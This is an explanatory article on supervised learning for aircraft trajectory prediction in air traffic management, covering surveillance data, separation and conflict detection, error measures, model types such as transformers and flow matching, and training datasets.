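# Supervised learning for aircraft and drone trajectory prediction: accuracy, data and safety in air traffic management

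## What is trajectory prediction, and what does air traffic management use it for?

Aircraft trajectory prediction means estimating where an aircraft will be at given times in the future. According to the online reference work Encyclopedia.pub, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, define a trajectory as a description of a flight path in latitude, longitude, altitude and time. Time matters because two aircraft can safely pass through the same point if they do so ten minutes apart.

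Air traffic management, the set of services that keep flights apart and moving, has used such forecasts for decades. The traditional method computes them from flight plans and the physics of flight. In supervised learning, engineers instead fit a statistical model to recorded flights, whose later paths are known, and then apply it to flights still in the air. How accurate a forecast has to be depends on its purpose and its look-ahead time, which is how far into the future it reaches.

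### Where the observations come from

A prediction starts from an estimate of where the aircraft is now. Primary radar gets this from the echo of its pulse off the airframe. Secondary radar sends a query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code and usually the pressure altitude. With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), the aircraft broadcasts its identity, position and velocity without waiting for a query. A fourth source, according to the magazine Flying, is multilateration, which calculates a position from the small differences in when the same signal reaches several ground receivers.

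Tracking software turns these reports into a state consisting of the aircraft's position, altitude and velocity. The accuracy of that state limits the accuracy of any prediction based on it. For example, some transponders report altitude in 25-foot steps and others in 100-foot steps, and the larger steps make estimates of climb rate less precise.

### Planning traffic hours ahead

Traffic flow management uses the longest look-ahead times, up to several hours. *Measuring Uncertainty in Airspace Demand Predictions for Traffic Flow Management Applications* describes traffic flow management in the United States as the FAA's effort to balance the capacity of airports and airspace with the demand for them. Planners want to know how many flights will be in each sector, the volume of airspace that one controller or one team handles. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace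 Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) explained how the FAA's system raised an alert for any 15-minute interval in which predicted demand exceeded a set limit. At this range, a position error of a few miles rarely matters, because the flight will usually still be in the right sector during the right interval. A departure that leaves forty minutes late causes a much larger error in the count.

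Arrival sequencing uses predictions about an hour ahead. Aircraft land on a runway one at a time, and software called an arrival manager needs a predicted arrival time for every inbound flight to propose a sequence. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's partnership for air traffic management research, describes a version that plans arrivals an hour or more before touchdown. Controllers far from the airport can then slow an aircraft early, so that it spends less time circling in a holding pattern. SESAR's partners showed that this works up to 200 nautical miles from the airport. The European ATM Master Plan's *Arrival Management Extended to En-route Airspace* (2022) calls for at least 180 nautical miles at the busiest airports, with exceptions where geography makes the distance pointless, and the SESAR Deployment Manager's *XMAN* project page mentions 350 in some cases. Sequencing depends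 on when an aircraft reaches the runway, so a forecast that is two miles off to one side can still be good.

### Keeping aircraft apart

At shorter look-ahead times, air traffic management uses the forecasts to keep pairs of aircraft apart. The separation minimum is the smallest horizontal or vertical distance that the rules allow between two aircraft. Under radar control, the horizontal minimum is commonly 3 nautical miles around airports and 5 en route, and the vertical minimum is usually 1,000 feet.

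Under the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, the 3-mile minimum applies within 40 miles of a single ordinary radar antenna and rises to 5 miles beyond that. The 5-mile en route minimum rises to 10 miles at 60,000 feet and above, while aircraft already established on final approach may follow each other at 2.5 miles if several conditions hold. Aircraft behind heavy ones need more separation because of wake turbulence. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* gives the vertical minimum as 2,000 feet for altitudes above about 29,000 feet, or 1,000 feet for approved aircraft where reduced minima apply.

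Aircraft are separated if either the horizontal or the vertical distance between them meets the minimum, so two airliners that cross at the same point with 1,000 feet between them are separated. A loss of separation occurs only when both distances are below the minimum at the same time, and even then a collision may still be unlikely. For example, two aircraft en route at the same altitude and 4 nautical miles (more than seven kilometres) apart have lost separation. The minima leave room for surveillance errors and for the time that people take to react.

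A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, as defined in EUROCONTROL's (2017) guidelines for short-term conflict alert. Some other sources call the actual loss of separation a "conflict", so a count of conflicts may refer to forecasts in one publication and incidents in another.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) divides collision prevention into three layers. The first is strategic and includes airspace design and flow management. The second is separation provision, in which controllers intervene to keep aircraft the required distance apart. The third is collision avoidance, for cases in which the first two have failed.

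Medium-term conflict detection supports separation provision. SKYbrary's aviation-safety encyclopedia entry *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) gives it a look-ahead time of up to 20 minutes, and Nöhren and colleagues give a typical range of 5 to 20. The software predicts each flight's trajectory, compares the trajectories, and notifies the planning controller of any two flights that might come closer than a set distance. Because the predictions are uncertain, this distance can be larger than the separation minimum. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) reported a design with such a buffer. The planning controller can ignore the warning, change the conditions under which a flight enters or leaves the sector, or leave the pair to the controller who talks to the pilots. That controller may have a related aid, the Tactical Controller Tool, which usually covers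 up to the next 8 minutes.

Short-term conflict alert is a safety net that gives up to two minutes' warning. Under EUROCONTROL's guidelines, its sole purpose is to enhance safety, and planners should ignore it when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take. Where the geometry of the encounter allows, the warning has to be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, work out a solution and issue an instruction, and for the crew to read it back and manoeuvre.

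Earlier warnings require the system to extrapolate further, which produces more nuisance alerts, meaning alerts for pairs of aircraft that would have stayed separated anyway. Controllers who see many of these stop trusting the system. The guidelines therefore recommend a balance, and state that the system will not give adequate warning of every relevant situation. A missed alert is a real conflict that the system fails to report or reports too late to act on. Better algorithms can improve the balance to some extent. On real traffic data, a prototype from the SESAR Joint Undertaking had a false-alert rate 15% lower than the existing system's, while maintaining detection of genuine conflicts.

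In the last seconds before a possible collision, an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) makes its own forecast, independently of the ground. The established version, TCAS II, estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which it is shrinking, with a correction for slow closures. The *ACAS Guide* lists alert thresholds that depend on altitude. A traffic advisory, which draws the crew's attention to the other aircraft, comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, and a resolution advisory, which directs the crew's climb or descent, comes 15 to 35 seconds before.

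Collision avoidance systems do not warn of loss of separation, as EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) points out. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so they are almost 9 miles apart 35 seconds before they meet. A resolution advisory can therefore come while they are still separated. If one jet is instead 4 miles behind another at the same altitude and flying 20 knots faster, separation is already lost, but the follower needs twelve minutes to catch up, so the collision avoidance system does not need to react.

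The designated successor, ACAS Xa, instead estimates some 10 million possible future states of the two aircraft about once a second. It chooses its advice from a table that its designers optimised against a probabilistic model of the airspace. Related versions exist for uncrewed aircraft, and separate traffic management services for these aircraft are also being developed.

### How a traditional predictor works

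Longer forecasts need more than a position and a speed, so a traditional predictor combines the aircraft's last known state with its assumed flight intent, a model of its performance and a wind forecast. Flight intent is what the aircraft is meant to do next, according to its flight plan and clearances.

Karr, Vivona and colleagues describe one such predictor, which NASA helped to develop, in *Point-Mass Aircraft Trajectory Prediction Using a Hierarchical, Highly-Adaptable Software Design*. The predictor treats the aircraft as a single point with mass and separates a behavioural layer from a mathematical one. In such a design, the behavioural layer turns the intent into a series of manoeuvres, for example a climb at constant airspeed to a given altitude, then level flight, then a turn at a waypoint. The mathematical layer calculates the resulting motion. The performance model supplies thrust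 and drag for the aircraft type, which together with the weight determine how fast the aircraft can climb or accelerate. The program uses the wind to convert speed through the air into speed over the ground. It moves the point forward by a small time step and repeats the calculation until the end of the look-ahead time. As new surveillance reports arrive, the system can compare them with the forecast and correct it.

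Almost all of these inputs are uncertain, as Rudnyk, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2019) note in *Trajectory Prediction Sensitivity Analysis Using Monte Carlo Simulations Based on Inputs’ Distributions*, which simulates how that uncertainty affects forecasts of up to 20 minutes. The ground system may not know the aircraft's weight or the speed the crew has chosen. Nöhren and colleagues single out wind, aircraft speed and the delay before a pilot carries out an instruction. Their method repeats the forecast many times with random variations in all three, and takes the share of runs in which two flights come too close as the probability of a conflict.

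The simplest predictor ignores intent altogether. The constant-velocity baseline assumes that the aircraft keeps its last observed speed and direction:

$$\hat{p}(t) = p_0 + v_0\,t$$

Here $p_0$ is the last position, $v_0$ the last velocity and $t$ the look-ahead time. For an airliner in steady cruise, this baseline is hard to improve on over a minute or two. It fails when the velocity changes. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute towards another that is 3,000 feet above it, and is cleared to level off 1,000 feet below the other. The baseline predicts that it will reach the other aircraft's altitude after 90 seconds, but it levels off after 60 and the pair stays separated. Short-term conflict alert can avoid this nuisance alert if it uses the cleared altitude, as EUROCONTROL's guidelines recommend. TCAS II, which has no access to clearances, uses a shorter time threshold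 in some of these encounters to allow more time to detect the levelling-off.

The baseline also serves researchers as a yardstick. A learned model that cannot beat it on the same flights has added nothing.

### Measuring the error

The difference between an aircraft's predicted and actual positions has three components. Along-track error is how far the aircraft is ahead of or behind the predicted position in the direction of flight. Cross-track error is how far it is to the side, and vertical error is the difference in altitude.

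Many publications compress these into one or two numbers. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the whole look-ahead time, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of it. For $T$ predicted points,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T\rVert$$

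Take an invented four-minute forecast with one point per minute, and distances in nautical miles:

| Minute | Along-track error | Cross-track error | Horizontal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The ADE is 1.25 miles and the FDE is 2.0 miles. A second predictor that is off by 1.25 miles at every minute has the same ADE but an FDE of 1.25 miles, so it would be the better choice for predicting position at minute four.

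A large vertical error can also have little effect on either measure. If the altitude forecast at minute four is wrong by 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation minimum, including that error raises the FDE only from 2.00 to 2.01 nautical miles, because 1,000 feet is about 0.16 nautical miles.

Along-track error often comes from speed. One knot is one nautical mile per hour, so an aircraft that flies 10 knots faster than predicted is 10 × 10/60, or about 1.7 nautical miles, ahead of its forecast after ten minutes. That is a third of the en-route minimum, from a speed error of roughly 2% for a jet. At the look-ahead times of the various uses, the same 10 knots produce these errors:

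| Use | Look-ahead time | Along-track error (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory in the cockpit | 35 seconds | 0.1 |
| Short-term conflict alert | 2 minutes | 0.3 |
| Tactical Controller Tool | 8 minutes | 1.3 |
| Medium-term conflict detection | 20 minutes | 3.3 |
| Arrival sequencing | 1 hour | 10 |

Errors in direction and climb rate grow in the same way. At 450 knots, a one-degree heading error puts the aircraft 1.3 miles to the side of its predicted position after ten minutes. A climb-rate error of 200 feet per minute removes 1,000 feet of vertical separation in five minutes. Real errors grow less evenly because winds shift and crews adjust their speed, and a single unexpected turn can cause a larger error than all of these.

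## How does a supervised model learn to predict a flight path?

Flights around an airport often turn in the same places, and a supervised model learns such patterns from recorded flights. Engineers give the model the first part of a recorded flight, compare its forecast with what the aircraft did next, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. They repeat this over many thousands of examples.

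### Cutting flights into examples

Flights differ in length, and most models need inputs of a fixed size, so researchers first cut each recording into windows. In *FlowATC*, Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) describe a model of the same name for the airspace around San Francisco Bay. They collected 12 days of ADS-B reports and split a track wherever the callsign changed or the reports stopped for more than 120 seconds. They then moved a window of 86 consecutive reports along each piece, ten reports at a time, which produced about 1.35 million windows. The model takes the first 43 reports in each window as input and learns to predict the last 43. Reports arrive about three seconds apart, so each half covers roughly two minutes.

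Successive windows share 76 of their 86 reports. If one went into the training data and the next into the test data, the test would mostly measure how well the model had memorised its training data. Petit and colleagues therefore put all windows from one aircraft in the same set, with 85% of the aircraft for training, 10% for validation (checks made during training) and 5% for the final test.

The ratio of observed flight time to predicted flight time varies a lot between studies. In *A Non-autoregressive Multi-Horizon Flight Trajectory Prediction Framework with Gray Code Representation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) predicted five minutes of flight from the previous three. In *ASCENT*, Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026) predicted two minutes from as little as 11 seconds, for light aircraft near an airport without a control tower.

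Most flying is straight, so a random sample of windows contains few turns. Figuet, Krauth and Barry (2026), in *Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching*, made sure that at least 30% of their training windows contained a turn, and left the test set unchanged. Turns may therefore be more common in the training data than in real flights, which can inflate the probability that the model assigns to them.

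### Absolute and aircraft-centred coordinates

Latitude, longitude and heading make poor inputs. A degree of longitude is 60 nautical miles at the equator but only about 47 at San Francisco, and a heading jumps from 359 degrees to 0 when an aircraft turns slightly through north. FlowATC instead uses metres east and north of San Francisco airport, altitude, and the three components of velocity. It normalises each of these six features by subtracting the feature's mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, errors in positions of tens of thousands of metres would far outweigh errors in velocities of a hundred or so metres per second when the model adds up its errors.

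Coordinates fixed to the ground are called absolute. In the alternative, aircraft-centred frame, the last observed position is the origin and the last observed direction of flight points forward. For an aircraft last seen at $(x_0, y_0)$, in miles east and north, on a track $\psi$ clockwise from north, a later position $(x, y)$ becomes

$$\text{forward} = (x-x_0)\sin\psi + (y-y_0)\cos\psi$$
$$\text{right} = (x-x_0)\cos\psi - (y-y_0)\sin\psi$$

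Suppose an eastbound aircraft at (10, 5), measured in miles, is later at (12, 6), and a northbound one at (−20, 30) is later at (−21, 32). These movements look unrelated in absolute coordinates, but in aircraft-centred coordinates both aircraft end up two miles ahead and one mile to the left of where they started. Every left turn in the recordings then helps the model learn what a left turn looks like, wherever it happened.

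An aircraft-centred frame discards absolute location, so a model that has only these coordinates cannot tell whether a runway lies ahead. With absolute coordinates, it can learn that aircraft at a certain point, on a certain track, usually turn. FlowATC had no charts or route labels, yet its forecasts reproduced the shape of a published departure procedure from San Francisco. Prutsch and colleagues point out that absolute coordinates also bias a model towards particular positions, which makes it harder to learn turns, climbs and descents as general patterns. What the model learns about specific locations is also no use elsewhere.

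Several models therefore use both aircraft-centred and absolute coordinates. Prutsch and colleagues shift and rotate each track into an aircraft-centred frame, then give the network the aircraft's absolute position and orientation as an extra input. Figuet and colleagues use a similar approach, with the extra input supplied as a separate list of eight numbers. In a comparison on the airport data used for ASCENT, the closest of five predicted paths ended 0.98 km from the true position with aircraft-centred input alone. The error fell to 0.60 km with either absolute coordinates or the combination, and the combination was slightly more accurate over the whole path. Pilots at that airport fly a standard circuit around the runway, so knowing the aircraft's location evidently mattered more than the choice of frame. It also tied the model to that airport. Prutsch and colleagues note that the model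 implicitly learns runway locations, which is an obstacle to using it at other airports without further training.

### Adjusting the model

Write $X$ for the observed half of a window, $Y$ for the true future and $f_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters (1.5 million of them in the smallest FlowATC). In the simplest kind of training, an optimiser looks for the parameters that minimise the average squared difference over $N$ windows:

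$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(X_i) - Y_i\rVert^2$$

The optimiser takes a batch of a few hundred windows, calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next batch. If training goes on too long, the model improves only on the flights it has already seen. Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverted Transformer for Flight Trajectory Prediction*, stopped training once the validation error had not improved for ten passes through the data.

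For a live flight, the software applies the same conversion and normalisation to the latest reports, runs the model once, and converts the output back to positions on the map.

### One step at a time, or all at once

To produce a five-minute forecast, a model can predict only the next point, add that point to its input as if it were a radar or ADS-B report, and repeat. Alternatively, it can output all the future points at once.

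The step-by-step method accumulates errors because each prediction becomes an input to the next. Suppose a model sets the aircraft's heading one degree too far left at each 20-second step. After 15 steps, the predicted heading is 15 degrees off. The inputs also become less like the training data, which contained only real tracks.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect with two transformers, a type of network explained below. One predicted the next point and ran repeatedly on its own output, while the other predicted the whole sequence at once. Their mean errors were similar over the first 20 seconds, at 0.65 and 0.67 km, but over five minutes the step-by-step model's mean error was 4.50 km and the whole-sequence model's was 2.01 km. Shorter time steps increase the error, because predicting the same distance into the future takes more of them. Xiang and Chen (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic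 Trajectory Learning with High Temporal Resolution in Terminal Airspace*, found that an existing network did much worse when it predicted every second than when it predicted every ten seconds.

Parallel output is also faster. Guo and colleagues' model, FlightBERT++, computes all 15 points together in 7 milliseconds, while its step-by-step predecessor took 201 milliseconds. However, the step-by-step method can keep predicting for as long as needed, whereas most parallel models stop at the look-ahead time they were built for.

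FlightBERT++ also predicts changes in position, altitude and speed instead of their absolute values. The model outputs numbers as binary digits, and in ordinary eight-digit binary, getting the first digit wrong turns 100 into 228. Changes between successive points are small numbers that need fewer digits, so the largest possible error is smaller.

### The average of two futures

Even a perfectly trained model can give a useless answer if it minimises squared error. Take one observed history $X$ and suppose that several futures $Y$ can follow it. Let $m$ be their average, weighted by probability, which is called the conditional mean. For any single forecast $c$,

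$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert c-Y\rVert^2 \mid X\big] = \lVert c-m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert Y-m\rVert^2 \mid X\big]$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the model can reduce only the first term, which is zero when $c = m$. The best forecast by this measure is therefore the conditional mean.

The conditional mean is a good prediction if the possible futures cluster around one path, as they do when only the exact speed is uncertain. But suppose an aircraft flying at 240 knots is equally likely to go straight on or turn left by 90 degrees. Ignoring the time the turn takes, after two minutes it will be either 8 nautical miles ahead or 8 nautical miles to the left. The conditional mean is 4 nautical miles ahead and 4 to the left.

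| Forecast | Error if it goes straight (NM) | Error if it turns left (NM) | Mean squared error | Mean error (NM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 11.3 | 64 | 5.7 |
| Left turn | 11.3 | 0 | 64 | 5.7 |
| Conditional mean | 5.7 | 5.7 | 32 | 5.7 |

Predicting the mean halves the expected squared error compared with predicting either route, but no aircraft flies the mean path. It runs diagonally between the two real routes at 170 knots, and its endpoint is 5.7 miles from the end of each, which is more than the en-route separation minimum. If a second aircraft were due at the end of the straight route at that moment and at the same altitude, a conflict detector using this forecast would give no warning, even though the two aircraft would have a one-in-two chance of meeting.

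Training on plain distance instead of squared distance changes the outcome but does not solve the problem. If going straight and turning left are equally likely, all three forecasts have the same mean error. If the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of going straight, forecasting the straight path gives the lowest mean error. The aircraft could at least fly that path, but the forecast leaves out the possible left turn.

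Petit and colleagues stress that this limit is unrelated to the size of the network. More recordings would not help either, but an input that distinguishes the two cases would, such as the clearance the controller has just given. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026) argues on these grounds that models that learn from past tracks are better suited to highly procedural airspace, such as the area around a large airport, than to en-route airspace, where aircraft movements depend on clearances. Without the clearance or a similar input, the remaining option is to predict more than one possible path.

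### Networks that give one answer

*The Evolution and Taxonomy of Deep Learning Models for Aircraft Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reviews 46 studies and classifies their models as recurrent, attention-based, graph-based, generative or hybrid. The first three labels describe how a network reads its input. The result above applies to all three in their usual form, with one output and a squared-error loss.

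A recurrent network processes the track one report at a time, using each report to update a running summary stored as a list of numbers. In plain recurrent networks, the influence of early reports fades quickly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates, small learned functions that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new report to add. LSTMs were among the first deep networks used in this field and remain a common baseline.

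A transformer compares all points of the track with one another directly. From each point it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a key, the central operation, called attention, is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each query matches each key, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The new description of each point is a weighted average of all the values. A report from two minutes ago can therefore count as much as the latest one, if that proved useful in training.

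Other traffic can narrow down an aircraft's possible paths, since an aircraft joining a busy arrival stream has to fit around the others. Graph models treat each aircraft as a node and pass information along the links between them. Yoon and Lee's transformer, MAIFormer, uses the same idea. One layer relates the latitude, longitude and altitude histories of a single aircraft, and the next applies attention between whole aircraft. Yoon and Lee tested it on arrivals at Incheon in South Korea, against two other multi-aircraft models and three single-aircraft models. The single-aircraft models were slightly better at predicting six seconds ahead, presumably because current speed and heading almost entirely determine where an aircraft will be that soon. At two minutes, all three multi-aircraft models were ahead. In one example, the competing models predicted that an aircraft would move in front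 of another already established in the arrival stream, while MAIFormer correctly placed it behind. The positions of nearby aircraft provided information that might otherwise have come from a clearance. MAIFormer still predicts only one path per aircraft, and it was trained on squared error.

### Networks that give several futures

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) summarises the past, draws a hidden variable at random, and decodes the two together into a path, so each draw can give a different future. During training, another component also sees the true future and encodes it in the hidden variable, while a penalty keeps that encoding close to what the model would predict from the past alone. In practice, the draws can be nearly alike. Petit and colleagues built a CVAE with 25 hidden categories, and for a given history about 95% of the probability fell on a single category. Most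 of the variety in its forecasts came from noise added at the end.

Learned mode queries are a more direct solution. ASCENT stores a fixed number of learned vectors, adds each to the same summary of the past, and decodes each sum into a path and a probability. Its winner-takes-all training rule corrects only the path closest to the true one in each example and raises that path's probability. In the left-turn case, suppose two predicted paths both lie near the middle when training begins. The one slightly further left will be closest to the left-turning examples, so training will correct it only towards those, until it turns left and the other goes straight. Because the number of paths is fixed in advance, a rare manoeuvre may not get its own path.

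Other models give a separate probability distribution of positions for each future moment. As *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) notes, this does not directly provide whole trajectories. Such a model can give an aircraft a 50% chance of being on the left at one minute and the same chance at two minutes, without indicating that an aircraft on the left at one minute will still be there at two. Xiang and Chen had a related problem with mixture models, which describe the future as a weighted sum of bell-shaped probability distributions. When they used many input features at once, each predicted point was fairly close to the true position, but the path jumped around. To address this, they had a neural network predict a rough guide path first, then used the mixture model to refine it.

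Diffusion models generate complete paths from noise. In training, the software adds random noise to a recorded future path, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the observed past path as a guide. Petit and colleagues' diffusion model used 1,000 noise levels in training and 100 removal steps per forecast.

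### Flow matching, step by step

Flow matching also turns noise into flight paths, but it moves from one to the other more directly. *Efficient Trajectory Forecasting and Generation with Conditional Flow Matching* (2024) applied the method to trajectory forecasting, with aircraft among its test cases. FlowATC also uses flow matching.

Each training example starts from a window with a past $X$ and a true future $Y$, both normalised. The future has 43 reports with six features each, or 258 numbers.

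1. The software draws 258 random numbers $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. It draws a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, which marks progress from noise to path and has nothing to do with clock time.
3. It blends noise and truth into $(1-\tau)\varepsilon + \tau Y$.
4. The network $u_\theta$ receives the blend, $\tau$ and the observed past, and outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and rate at which the blend should change as $\tau$ increases.
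5. The optimiser compares this output with the correct velocity, which on a straight line from $\varepsilon$ to $Y$ is simply $Y-\varepsilon$.

Averaged over all the random draws, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,\varepsilon,\,(X,Y)}\Big\lVert u_\theta\big((1-\tau)\varepsilon+\tau Y,\ \tau \mid X\big) - (Y-\varepsilon)\Big\rVert^2$$

Figuet and colleagues draw $\tau$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Petit and colleagues use a distribution that puts half the draws above 0.73, so that training concentrates on blends that already resemble a flight path.

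The network is a transformer that treats the 43 observed reports and the 43 noisy ones as one sequence. It uses the whole sequence to process the noisy reports but only the observed reports to process the observed ones, so noise cannot affect its representation of the past.

To make a forecast, the software draws fresh noise $y_0$ and follows the learned velocity in 20 equal steps:

$$y_{n+1} = y_n + \frac{1}{20}\,u_\theta\!\left(y_n,\ \frac{n}{20}\ \Big|\ X\right), \qquad n = 0, 1, \ldots, 19$$

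After the last step, $y_{20}$ is a normalised flight path, which the software converts back to metres. Repeating the steps with new random noise gives another path. The smallest FlowATC model generated 20 paths in 24 milliseconds on one graphics card, compared with 120 milliseconds for a diffusion model of the same size.

The loss is still a squared error, so it may seem odd that the result is not another average. The network does learn a conditional mean, but it is the mean velocity at a given point on the way, and that point already carries information about where the path is heading. A one-number version makes this visible. Let straight on be $+1$ and the left turn $-1$, each with probability one half. The ideal velocity is then

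$$u^*(y,\tau) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(\tau y/(1-\tau)^2\big) - y}{1-\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ this equals $-y$, which points towards the average, zero. Halfway along, a point at $y = 0.3$ has a velocity of about $+0.47$, towards straight on, while a point at $-0.3$ moves equally fast towards the left turn. Noise that starts above zero ends at $+1$ and noise that starts below zero ends at $-1$, so half the forecasts go each way and none ends in the middle.

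For a real network this holds only approximately, since neither the training nor the 20 steps is exact. The network also reproduces the spread of past traffic, with no information about what this crew has been told. Petit and colleagues tried FlowATC on 40 departures from San Francisco that all flew north. Another common departure starts with the same right turn but continues east, and the sampled paths included both routes.

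### Best-of-K error

A model with several answers needs a different measure of error. Best-of-K error takes $K$ predicted trajectories, waits until the true one is known, and counts only the closest. With $\text{ADE}^{(k)}$ and $\text{FDE}^{(k)}$ for the average and final displacement errors of the $k$-th forecast,

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\,\text{ADE}^{(k)} \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k}\,\text{FDE}^{(k)}$$

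The minimum applies to each measure separately, so the two figures for one flight can come from two different forecasts.

A model does well on this measure if at least one of its predicted paths is close to the actual one. A model that predicts both the left turn and the straight path has an error of zero whichever happens, while the conditional mean is still 5.7 miles off. But the score is the same whether the model gave the left turn a probability of 50% or 1%, and adding 18 more paths in random directions would not worsen it.

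Best-of-K error even favours forecasts that are too spread out. *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) showed that for large $K$, the distribution with the lowest expected best-of-K error is roughly the square root of the true distribution, rescaled to sum to 1. In a simulation with a one-dimensional bell curve and 256 draws, this distribution scored best, although it is about 41% wider than the true one. By the same rule, if two equally narrow branches have true probabilities of 90% and 10%, a forecast of 75% and 25% would score best. Winner-takes-all training also minimises a best-of-K error, which is one reason ASCENT learns the probabilities of its paths with a separate loss.

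Best-of-$K$ error also falls as $K$ grows, for any model whose forecasts vary. A single path from the smallest FlowATC had about the same average error as the constant-velocity baseline, while the closest of 20 paths had less than a third of that error. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) lists a measure that combines the results for all values of $K$, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single choice. *Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization* (2024) treats choosing which $K$ paths to submit as a separate optimisation, in which the best set depends on the loss. Paths picked to lower minADE may therefore be a poor set for judging the risk of collision. A conflict detector has to work with the whole set, because nobody can tell which path is closest until the aircraft has flown.

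## What data do the models need, and what is missing from it?

Most public flight recordings contain only positions, speeds and times. They leave out the controller's instructions, which would show whether an aircraft is about to turn left or continue straight. *The Evolution and Taxonomy of Deep Learning Models for Aircraft Trajectory Prediction* covers 46 studies. Twelve used the OpenSky Network, a free archive of ADS-B reports, and another twelve used commercial flight-tracking services. Only one used the Swedish dataset that includes controllers' clearances.

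### What each source records

For FlowATC, Petit and colleagues collected 21.5 million reports from aircraft within 60 nautical miles of San Francisco Bay by querying a public ADS-B feed every two seconds in April 2026. Each report gives the aircraft's identity, position, pressure altitude, ground speed, direction and climb rate, but not its weight, planned route or instructions from controllers. About 42% of the aircraft were large airliners and 32% were light aircraft, which fly very differently.

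OpenSky's coverage is dense in Europe and North America and sparse elsewhere. It also depends on altitude, because ADS-B signals travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth's curvature blocks them. Over flat ground, a receiver can pick up an aircraft at 35,000 feet from about 230 nautical miles away, but one at 1,000 feet from only about 39. The archive can therefore miss traffic at a small airport with no receiver nearby, even though it fully records the airliners passing overhead. Small drones generally do not broadcast ADS-B.

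Radar locates an aircraft without relying on the aircraft's own navigation. The software company SkySoft ATM (2021) published 35 days of secondary-radar data from European airspace, with more than 33 million points at four-second intervals, including wind information from the aircraft. Such releases are uncommon, and researchers often need permission or a joint project to get radar tracks from the FAA, EUROCONTROL or the Chinese and British authorities.

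Flight plans give the intended route and cruising altitude, but little detail about how the aircraft will climb or descend. Schimpf, Knoblock and colleagues, in *A Generalized Approach to Aircraft Trajectory Prediction via Supervised Deep Learning* (2023), drew straight lines between the planned points and got climbs that were too steep for a real aircraft. Using more realistic climb rates did not improve their altitude forecasts. They suspect the main reason is congestion near airports, where controllers often hold aircraft above or below the planned altitude.

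Files that mix plans with observations can also be misleading. *On Demand Data Analysis and Filtering for Inaccurate Flight Trajectories* (2014) examined the m3 format, which keeps the original plan unless radar shows a large enough difference. Many flights therefore had outdated trajectories, and a search through one day of traffic found many losses of separation that had never happened. The study filtered out unreliable segments with a time threshold of 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes).

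Controllers give many of their clearances by voice, and these are the hardest data to get. *Integrating spoken instructions into flight trajectory prediction to optimize automation* (2023) calls their absence from traffic prediction a major limitation of current control systems and proposes adding them as an input. Petit and colleagues plan to add them using radio transcripts from Bay Area towers. Some clearances are available in digital form. SkySoft ATM (2024) released altitude tracks for over 25,000 European flights, each with the flight level the controller had cleared it to.

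The most complete public set is the *SCAT dataset* (Nilsson and Unger, 2022), which comes from Sweden's air traffic control system. It covers almost 170,000 flights and combines surveillance data with updated flight plans, clearances and weather forecasts. Its 13 weeks of data are spread over a year and include all four seasons. It also contains the control system's own trajectory predictions, so researchers could compare a learned model with an operational predictor on the same flights. It excludes military and private aircraft, so it is of little use for learning how light aircraft behave.

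Weather data vary widely in detail. Schimpf and colleagues list one US source with a value every 12 km and an update every six hours, and another with a value every 1.85 km and updates every few minutes. They trained and tested their models on measured weather to avoid forecasting errors. A live system that predicts a five-hour flight at departure would have only a forecast for the later hours, so its predictions may be somewhat less accurate than theirs.

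### Gaps, irregular timing and false positions

ADS-B reports reach the archive at irregular intervals. In the Bay Area data, the intervals averaged three seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.4 seconds. The future half of a FlowATC window could therefore be much shorter or longer than two minutes, with the middle 80% ranging from 95 to 165 seconds. An aircraft at 240 knots flies 4.7 nautical miles in the 70 seconds between those two values, so a model that measured time only by counting reports would make large errors even in straight flight. FlowATC therefore receives the time of each report and the future times for which it must predict a position.

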